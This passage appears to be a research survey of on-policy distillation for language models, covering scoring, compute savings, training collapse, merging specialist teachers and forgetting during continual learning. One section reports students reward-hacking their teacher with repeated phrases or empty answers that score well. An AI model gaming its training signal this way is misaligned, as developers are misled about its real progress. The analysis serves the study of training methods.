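The problem may grow as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours and to give clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But a finished result also contains more unread code, and if the program appears to work, users may approve parts they would have rejected on inspection. A developer would need to run security scans and have experts review a random sample of accepted work to find such faults.

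## How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher model scores every token of the student's answer. This gives more detail than user feedback does. When a programmer rejects a suggestion from Cursor's Tab, the training program gets one number for the whole suggestion. That may be enough for a short edit, but a worked solution to a maths problem can run to thousands of tokens, and one number doesn't show where the solution went wrong. The prompts may come from real users, but the method doesn't need their reactions.

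### How small errors build up

An older method is to fine-tune the student on answers the teacher wrote. Like other off-policy training, this gives the student little practice at continuing after its own mistakes, so one mistake makes further ones more likely.

Robotics researchers studied this problem before large language models existed. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that copies an expert and chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. If the learner never gets back on course after its first mistake, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, such a learner makes about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 370 in 1,000 steps. A learner that recovers immediately averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and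 1 in 1,000.

The remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act for itself. The expert then gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far. After enough rounds, the learner's total task loss exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small if the expert can quickly repair the learner's mistakes, but otherwise it can be as large as T, which makes the guarantee no better than for plain copying.

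Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but with less feedback. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a single reward gives the same amount of information however long the answer is, while a teacher's scores for each token give more as the answer grows.

### From DAgger to language models

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) applied DAgger's idea to text. In their method, GKD, the developer chooses what fraction of the training answers the student writes and how to measure the student's distance from the teacher. They tested it on students with 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic, students that wrote all the training answers improved about twice as much as those trained with standard distillation. Every student had first been through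 supervised fine-tuning, because a teacher can give useful feedback only on answers of adequate quality.

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) scored each token partly by the probability the teacher assigned to everything that came after it. Small students sometimes wrote repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. The scores also favoured short answers, even empty ones, because each additional token lowers the total on average. The researchers reduced the repetition by mixing some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's while the student wrote, and corrected the scores for length.

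In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a simpler version that scores each token on its own. Zhao (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Adventures*, credits this version with renewing interest in the method.

### The algorithm in four steps

1. The training program loads the teacher, whose weights stay fixed.
2. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability it gave to each token.
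3. The teacher processes these answers and computes the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens.
4. The program scores every token and updates the student, which then writes new answers.

The score for the token y_t at position t is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t|x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

where π_T is the teacher, π_θ is the student, x is the prompt and y_{<t} is the answer up to that point. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.30. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is +1.10. Averaged over all the tokens the student might write at that position, the score equals minus the reverse KL divergence, so raising it moves the student towards the teacher. The update itself is the policy gradient that Cursor uses, with this score as the reward for each token.

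The smaller student writes the text, and the teacher only has to process it, which is much faster than writing it. The teacher can score an answer before the student finishes it. The method is also easy to add to existing software. Tang (2025) explains in *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL* that reinforcement learning programs already compare the policy with a reference model, so a developer can replace the reference model with the teacher and adjust the reward.

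In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan looks like arithmetic, but the answer is zero because the cubes melt. The student model did the arithmetic and got the wrong answer. The teacher penalised the tokens that began each misleading phrase, but not the final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it.

A token's score ignores the tokens that follow, so a token that leads to later mistakes is penalised only if the teacher gives it a low probability. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring tokens separately gives a biased estimate of how to reduce the KL divergence for whole answers. However, the estimate's variance grows at worst with T² instead of T⁴, where T is the length of the answer. For an answer ten times as long, the worst-case variance is 100 times as large instead of 10,000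 times. Thinking Machines Lab tried taking later tokens into account and saw no improvement.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Suppose a teacher is choosing among three possible next tokens. It gives two equally good tokens a probability of 0.49 each and a bad one 0.02. One student nearly always picks the same good token, while another picks each of the three equally often.

| Student's probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
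|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The first student has the lower reverse KL because the teacher gives reasonable probability to everything that student is likely to write. The second has the lower forward KL because it covers everything the teacher might write, even though it picks the bad token a third of the time. The choice of direction matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly or when training stops early.

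Gu and colleagues prefer reverse KL for small students because a small model can't reproduce everything a large one might write. Minimising forward KL can make the student spread probability over text the teacher would never produce. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task. In their summarisation tests, moving from forward towards reverse KL often made summaries better but less varied.

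A developer can use either direction with the student's own answers, and the basic on-policy loss in GKD uses forward KL. One reason to prefer reverse KL is that the program can estimate it from the single token the student wrote at each position, while comparing the full distributions takes far more data. Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* that a full comparison for a 1,000-token answer would need about 150 million log-probabilities with the vocabulary of a Qwen model. Developers who want more than one token per position therefore usually compare only the most likely ones.

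### How much computing it saves

The best-known figures come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open-weight models. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on answers written by larger models, then trained it further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. Both methods used only maths and coding prompts.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
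|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

AIME is a maths competition with 30 problems a year, and LiveCodeBench tests coding. Distillation gave better results on all three tests with a tenth of the GPU hours. But those hours cover only the last stage of training, so they exclude the training of the teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model. The saving is greatest for a company that wants several small models from one large one, and the Qwen team trained six this way.

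The report also suggests that distillation expanded the range of problems the student could solve. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. However, each increase is one more problem out of 30.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with its own set-up. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, and the model scored 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. For comparison, the lab estimated that continued fine-tuning on teacher-written answers would reach 70% at about 2 million prompts. It didn't run that training, but extrapolated from the earlier trend, in which scores rose with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The table shows the additional computing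 for each method, in floating-point operations.

| From 60% to 70% on AIME'24 | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More teacher-written answers (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The lab claims a 9- to 30-fold saving in compute, depending on whether the developer has to generate the teacher's answers. If a suitable dataset already exists, the extrapolated method uses only the student's 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, about 9 times the total for distillation. If the developer has to generate the answers too, the ratio is about 30. Both figures leave out the initial fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. Including it for both methods reduces the saving, measured from the base model, to about 3.4 times with an existing dataset and 4.4 times without one.

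The lab didn't run reinforcement learning for this comparison either. It used the Qwen team's score and GPU hours, and judged that reinforcement learning took about as much computing as fine-tuning on 2 million prompts. In a separate experiment, the lab compared reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation directly. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME'24 score in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computing.

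That comparison is fairer because the two models started out identical. But the copy learned quickly only because reinforcement learning had already found a good strategy, and distillation can't replace that search. In another run, the lab distilled the teacher using a single maths prompt. The student wrote 5,120 answers to it and came close to the teacher's score. Distillation may therefore need few prompts when the student is already capable of what the teacher does.

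### Whether the student can exploit its teacher

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. This is true in the narrow sense that a student with zero divergence on every possible answer would behave exactly like the teacher. But training doesn't reach zero divergence, and the teacher's probabilities are only a guide to quality. They are least reliable on text that the teacher would never generate.

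Fu and colleagues describe a student that got stuck repeating itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the most likely continuation is often the same phrase again, so the teacher gave the repeated tokens high probabilities and training hardly reduced the repetition. Suppose a looping answer has a divergence of 0.5 per token for its first 20 tokens and 0.01 for the next 980, while a sound answer of 200 tokens has 0.05 throughout. The looping answer averages about 0.02 per token, so it looks closer to the teacher than the sound answer does. Gu and colleagues had reported the same kind of reward hacking in 2023.

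Accuracy can also fall while the divergence falls. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 models only on competition problems that the models currently failed. They tried several forms of on-policy distillation, and accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the training divergence generally kept falling. If rises and falls had been equally likely, all eight would have moved in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The same training improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when it wasn't concentrated on failures.

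The ice-cube puzzle suggests a likely reason. After an early mistake, a teacher that predicts the next token may continue the faulty reasoning instead of correcting it. The same condition applies in DAgger, where training on the learner's own situations helps only if the expert can recover from them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise warns that a student may produce text on which its teacher's corrections are unreliable.

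Even a teacher that judged every token consistently could pass on its own mistakes, so a developer should check the student's answers with something other than the teacher, such as a test of whether the final answer is correct.

### Why training sometimes collapses

Fu and colleagues found other weaknesses in the usual practice of scoring only the token the student wrote. Most tokens got a negative score, so the few positive ones had a large influence, and these could be filler words. The gaps between the two models' probabilities also became more extreme later in long answers.

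Differences in vocabulary can also distort the scores. The student and teacher may split the same text into different tokens, including the marker that opens a reasoning section. If the student splits this marker in a way the teacher wouldn't, the teacher assigns the pieces a low probability, and the student is penalized even though the text is the same. The simplest fix is to ignore such markers during training.

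Fu and colleagues also replaced the single-token score with a comparison over the K tokens with the highest probability under the teacher at each position. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths, using a teacher that averaged 56.0 across five tests.

| Student | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 28.2 |
| Single-token scores | 36.4 |
| Single-token scores, ignoring problem markers | 40.7 |
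| Top-K comparison | 41.7 |

Most of the improvement over single-token scores comes from ignoring the markers. That gain is itself uncertain, because most of it comes from AIME'24, where the student went from 3 to 8 correct answers out of 30. The comparison over K tokens did better in a run that alternated maths with simulated household tasks, averaging 41.7 on maths, against 34.8 for single-token scores and 36.6 for single-token scores that ignored the markers.

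Training can also become unstable when the program that writes the answers and the program that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In Zhao's basic version, this mismatch made the data slightly off-policy, and the errors grew over time. Training collapsed after about 120 updates, and the estimated KL divergence fell below zero, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Ignoring any token whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two kept training stable.

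Zhao then tested which tokens the student learns from. Training only on the 30% of tokens where the student and teacher disagreed most gave almost the same best score as training on all of them (21.38% against 21.44%). Training on the 30% where they disagreed least gave a best score of 8.93%. Zhao didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the drop to 8.93% is probably too large for that.

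Collapse has occurred in more than one code base. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student learning logic puzzles improved at first, collapsed midway through training, and was still worse than its teacher after recovering. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists remedies researchers have tried, including fine-tuning on teacher-written answers beforehand, choosing training data more carefully, limiting the size of each update, and correcting the student's partial answers before continuing.

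### What the student may not learn

A larger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student. Patiño and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with teachers of 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Distillation raised the student's score on AIME'25 by more than 39 points, with very similar results from both teachers, even though the larger teacher scored almost 10 points higher than the smaller one. The student's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, fell by about 10% with the larger teacher but stayed fairly stable with the smaller one. The researchers suspect that a small model can't absorb all of a much larger model's behavior. Zhao also saw little benefit from larger teachers, but suggests that the Qwen3 teachers may simply behave alike because the smaller ones learned from larger ones.

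The student also has difficulty learning answers it almost never writes. Suppose a fact is missing from its training, so it gives the right answer once in a million attempts. With 256 answers per update, as in Thinking Machines Lab's usual set-up, the right answer would appear about once in 3,900 updates. The teacher cannot reward that answer until the student writes it.

Comparing whole distributions doesn't fully solve this for reverse KL. If a student gives token i the probability p_i and the teacher gives it q_i, a small training step changes the student's internal score for that token in proportion to

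$$\text{forward: } q_i-p_i\qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p_i\left(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+D\right)$$

where D is the current reverse KL divergence. In the earlier example, the student that strongly favoured one good token gave the other a probability of 0.02, while the teacher gave it 0.49. The push towards the neglected token is 0.47 with forward KL and about 0.08 with reverse KL. If the student's probability is only 0.0001, the push with forward KL rises to 0.49, but with reverse KL it falls to about 0.001.

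*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports a matching result from an experiment with invented facts and procedures. Students had to look up numbers and combine them step by step. A student trained with reverse KL followed the format perfectly but got most of the new facts wrong, for example writing 0135 where the table had 8135. Training with forward KL and the same teacher taught the student the facts. Reverse KL worked well for skills. When the teacher knew how to solve problems with a branching structure, training with reverse KL corrected the order of the student's steps.

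This supports the usual practice of training on teacher-written answers first and using on-policy distillation afterwards. The Qwen team and Thinking Machines Lab both did this. It also means that on-policy distillation is a poor way to teach a deployed model about recent events or a company's documents unless the model has already trained on them.

Loss of variety is a related risk. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that reverse KL can stay low while the student matches the teacher poorly on less likely tokens. A model with one reliable way of solving a problem may be fine for arithmetic but less useful for writing fiction or generating several different ideas. The evidence is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that summaries were less varied with reverse KL, while Gu and colleagues report a negligible loss of diversity.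 The Qwen team's figures for 64 attempts show no narrowing on maths, but they count solved problems rather than different solutions.

Finally, the developer needs access to the teacher's token probabilities. This is simple for an open-weight model or the developer's own model. If a company provides only a model's text, a developer can still fine-tune on that text but can't score the student's tokens this way.

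### Merging several specialist teachers

Developers of large models increasingly use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models. They train copies of one model on different subjects, such as maths, coding and tool use, then train a single student on prompts from every subject. The specialist in each prompt's subject acts as the teacher. This avoids running reinforcement learning on all the subjects at once, where progress on one subject can undo progress on another.

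*Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model trained this way with seven specialist teachers. The student generated one answer to each prompt, in batches of 512, and the appropriate teacher scored the tokens. The developers switched off all other rewards, including those for correct answers, so the student learned only from the teachers' scores.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that compares the full distributions at every token and uses twelve specialist teachers of 250 billion parameters each. The specialists were too large to fit on the training chips together, so the developers stored them in ordinary memory and loaded one at a time, grouping answers by teacher to avoid frequent swaps. Because only one teacher scores each answer, adding specialists doesn't increase the number of scores to compute. The report cites earlier model-merging recipes from DeepSeek,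 NVIDIA and Xiaomi. Fu and colleagues list the open-weight models GLM-5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among those that use on-policy distillation or a similar method.

Combining teachers creates new problems. A subject with long answers contributes more tokens and can dominate training, and some requests belong to more than one subject. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes methods that balance the number of tokens from each subject, or choose a teacher for each token instead of each prompt. Some abilities may also have no specialist teacher. For those, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier version of the student as the teacher, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026).

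Merging specialists may not always require on-policy training. *Branch and Consolidate* cites evidence that fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists are still similar to the student. Developers can also average the models' weights, with no further training. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* found that averaging closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the specialists for models that handle images as well as text, but it cites another team's work on text models in which averaging closed less than half of the gap. Both methods take less compute than on-policy distillation, so developers whose specialists all come from the same recent model should probably try them first and use distillation for whatever gap remains.

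## Learning new material without losing old abilities

Developers merge specialist models before release, with full control over the training data. A model that learns from deployment must repeatedly learn new material, and each update can damage its existing abilities. To improve continually, it must learn something new in each round while keeping its earlier abilities, and sustain this over many rounds.

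Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, express the loss on an earlier task k after round i as

$$\eta_k(\pi^{(k)})-\eta_k(\pi^{(i)})$$

where π^(k) is the policy just after it trained on task k, π^(i) is the policy after round i, and η_k is the average reward on task k. A positive value means forgetting. A negative value means that later training improved the earlier task, an effect that *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) describes as backward transfer.

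Even small losses matter if they add up. If each update removed 2% of a model's remaining accuracy on some old task, the model would have 67% of its original accuracy after 20 updates. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, 20 updates would take about four days.

### Teaching a model a company's documents

Thinking Machines Lab tried one round of this kind to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions well. It started with Qwen3-8B, which already worked as an assistant but had never seen the documents. It tested the model with questions about the documents and with IFEval, an instruction-following test.

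| Model | Questions about documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original model | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the knowledge score but nearly halved the instruction-following score. Developers often try to prevent this loss by mixing in some of the model's original training data. The lab didn't have that data, so it had Qwen3-8B answer prompts from Tulu 3, a public chat dataset, and mixed in those answers. Mixtures with at least 30% chat data preserved most of the instruction-following ability, but none preserved all of it. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the model learned less and still lost some of its earlier ability.

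The lab then trained the model on only the chat prompts, using on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This restored nearly all of the instruction following. The knowledge score also rose, from 36% to 41%, although this phase included no documents. The model may have already learned more from the documents than its answers showed, and scored higher once it got better at answering questions again.

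Thinking Machines Lab suggests alternating the two phases to keep a model up to date, but reports only one round. The final model still got most questions about the documents wrong.

### How training on its own answers can make a model worse

The lab also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers to the Tulu 3 prompts. Instruction following got worse at every learning rate large enough to be practical, even though the model already writes such answers.

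The lab suggests that random variation between batches is the cause. Suppose the model answers a question "YES" half the time, but 5 of the 8 answers in a batch happen to be "YES". Fine-tuning on that batch makes "YES" slightly more likely. Such changes would cancel out on average if the model stayed the same, but after each update it differs slightly from the model that wrote the remaining data. Training is then off-policy, and errors can build up. The lab didn't test this explanation separately.

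On-policy distillation doesn't have this source of noise at the start, because while the teacher and student are identical, every token's score is exactly zero, whichever tokens the student writes. If the student later drifts, the fixed teacher pulls it back.

### Reinforcement learning compared with fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, and also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Because a method can appear to forget less by learning less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new and old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on older benchmarks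 barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing old abilities, most sharply in maths.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with different tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. A larger Llama model wrote the answers for fine-tuning. They measured the average drop in score on the other two tasks, as well as on a maths test and two safety tests. The table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop elsewhere, in percentage points.

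| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | +25.2, lost 27.8 | +11.1, lost 38.5 | +25.5, lost 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +18.4, lost 3.4 | +14.6, gained 0.2 | +60.4, gained 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | +24.2, lost 5.6 | +9.4, lost 14.6 | +10.4, lost 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | +17.0, lost 0.2 | +8.4, lost 0.2 | +29.2, gained 0.3 |

Fine-tuning harmed ordinary conversation even more. After fine-tuning on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO it was 42.0%. A drop to zero may mean that the model had stopped using its abilities rather than lost them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining, or a well-chosen prompt, restored forgotten abilities. The company assistant's quick recovery also fits this explanation.

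Both teams concluded that on-policy data is the part of reinforcement learning that prevents forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. An off-policy method that did penalise wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and usually saw little change.

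The answers can come from a somewhat older version of the model. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers collected once from the starting model, forgetting was severe. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it. This takes much less compute than sampling before every update, and it fits the finding that online DPO still works with somewhat old answers.

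### Why on-policy training might change a model less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attribute their result to how far training moves the model. They studied this in a small image classifier that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The classifier could answer with any even digit when shown an even one, so many different policies could get every answer right.

Suppose the image shows a 4, and the classifier gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "8" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits 0.6 in total. Keeping only the correct, even answers and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". The KL divergence from the original policy, with the new policy first, is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. A fine-tuning dataset that always labels the image "8" is equally correct, but matching it requires a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

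Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a policy's own answers in this way gives the always-correct policy closest to the original in KL divergence. Under further conditions, policy-gradient training also reaches the closest correct policy available to the model. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model towards the correct answers in its dataset, even if the model was unlikely to give them.

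They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. The classifier had already learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost while learning to label digits as odd or even. The KL divergence between the original and updated policies, measured only on digit images, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the classifier's weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Developers could use this measure to estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

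On-policy data may not be necessary to limit forgetting. Researchers calculated which correct labels would change a classifier least, and ordinary fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The equivalent answers for a language model are hard to calculate, but on-policy training tends towards them automatically.

Chen and colleagues used simple bell-shaped distributions to compare forgetting under forward KL and reverse KL, which reinforcement learning minimises. When the policy had a separate peak for each task, reverse KL moved only the new peak, while forward KL also took probability from the old one. This may seem odd, because reverse KL favours concentrating on a few good answers, which might be expected to erase old behaviour. Reverse KL did forget slightly more than forward KL when the policy had only one peak, which had to move away from the old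 task to reach the new one. A large language model probably resembles the case with separate peaks. But reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was far from anything the policy already did.

### Problems with the KL explanation

Later evidence only partly supports the link between KL divergence and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their small models, much weaker than in *RL's Razor*. Fine-tuning methods with lower divergence didn't always cause less forgetting. After training on MMLU, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 28.9 points on other tasks at a divergence of 48.4, but 34.6 points at 39.3. Divergences also can't be compared between training tasks. The same model lost 26.2 points at a divergence of 61.1 after training on IFEval, and 24.2 points at 1,254.7 after training on Countdown. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence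 from only 100 examples, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that divergence in a model's outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. It compares the two training methods on science questions with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

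Another difficulty is that the two methods may have different targets. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning towards a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, whereas plain fine-tuning data contain only the new behaviour. In that analysis, if old examples make up a fraction λ of the fine-tuning data, the model retains a share λ of the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such a comparison depends on the targets as well as the training objectives.

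Luo and colleagues make the strongest challenge, arguing that earlier tests often used datasets years older than the models, so the models may have already seen similar material. They instead trained vision-language models on five reasoning tasks released between May and October 2025, covering medicine, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty made new tasks harder to learn without preventing that forgetting.

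They attribute this to where the penalty is measured. GRPO compares the policies on prompts from the current task, but a model can stay almost the same on those and change a lot on earlier ones. They prove a limit based on earlier prompts instead:

$$|\eta_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi)-\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

Here π̃ is the policy before the new round and π is the policy after it. B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D̄ is the average per-token KL divergence, KL(π̃ ‖ π), on the old task. The limit is loose for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 1,000 tokens and an average divergence of 0.0001 per token, it allows accuracy to change by up to 22 percentage points.

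Developers often can't keep old prompts because of cost or privacy. Luo and colleagues therefore propose protecting the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, on the assumption that those tasks depend on them. Protecting these weights reduced forgetting in models of three sizes.

### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many developers have only examples of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), relies on the fact that a large model can often follow an example in its prompt without any training. It works as follows:

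1. The model, acting as the student, answers a prompt without help.
2. The training program shows a second copy the same prompt with an expert's answer to it, and asks for an answer in the copy's own way. This copy is the teacher.
3. The teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer.
4. The program moves the student towards those probabilities, so that it learns to answer as if it had seen the example.

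The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's during training. The method's derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice.

The method needs a teacher that performs better than the student but remains close to it. On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of tasks unaided and 100% when given a demonstration. Each demonstration was a correct response to the same task, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. The teacher seems to have used the expert's answer while keeping much of its own style.

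The team tested SDFT on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, a variant that reweights the data to imitate on-policy training, and Thinking Machines Lab's approach of fine-tuning first and then distilling from the original model. Only SDFT improved each new skill without a significant loss in other abilities. The Thinking Machines approach recovered only some of the lost abilities, a less favourable result than the lab itself had reported.

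The new facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. Indirect questions required the model to use the facts in ways the articles didn't state.

| Method | Fully correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
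| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article supplied with each question | 91% | 100% |

The weakness of on-policy distillation at teaching facts came from reverse KL. SDFT used forward KL, so its result doesn't contradict the earlier evidence. The last row also shows that developers may not need to train the model on a document if they can reliably find it when a user asks a question that it answers.

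How well SDFT works depends heavily on model size because a small model makes poor use of the demonstration. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with a 7-billion model and 7 points better with a 14-billion model. It also took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. The student models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, which they had learned from the teacher. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly stopped this.

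Self-distillation can also preserve behavior that is missing from the demonstrations. Olmo-3-7B-Think is a model that reasons at length before answering. Fine-tuning it on medical answers without written reasoning shortened its responses and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, its responses stayed nearly as long as before and its accuracy rose to 43.7%.

A related method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), trains the student on plain documents without having it generate any text. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) show the teacher the beginning of a document and train the student, which does not see that beginning, to match the teacher's predictions for the next sentence. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new documents, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its instruction-following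 score by nearly 15 points and its maths score by over 25, while DiSC lowered each by less than 5.

DiSC isn't on-policy, because the sentences it trains on come from the documents. Fine-tuning a model on documents it had rephrased in its own words caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. As with the specially chosen digit labels, the target the model is trained to match seems to affect forgetting at least as much as who wrote the text. Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the abilities that had improved most in a model's later training, such as instruction following, maths and coding, declined the most (with a correlation of about 0.9). This suggests that fine-tuning on documents partly undoes the training that made the model an assistant.

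### What happens over several rounds

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also trained one model on all three skills, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell as soon as training moved to the next. With SDFT, the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones.

A similar method did badly in a slightly longer test. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher model receives extra information, such as a correct solution or feedback on the student's attempt. They trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order, and compared SDPO with GRPO.

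SDPO learned faster at first. With a fixed teacher, it raised accuracy on AIME maths problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. After all four stages, though, the SDPO model had fallen back to 34.4% on AIME. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. In another SDPO run, the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's after every update. That model's scores collapsed after the third stage and stayed near zero. The GRPO model finished above its starting level in every category.

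GRPO had also improved the model's maths less in the first stage, so the comparison didn't control for how much each method changed the model. That might explain why SDPO lost more of its early gains, but not why tool use ended so far below its original level.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the teacher. If its weights follow the student's too quickly, the teacher picks up the student's bad habits and reinforces them. If the teacher never changes, it becomes outdated. In maths training, refreshing the teacher only once every ten updates worked better than either approach. They tested this only in single-task training, so it may not prevent collapse over a longer sequence of tasks.

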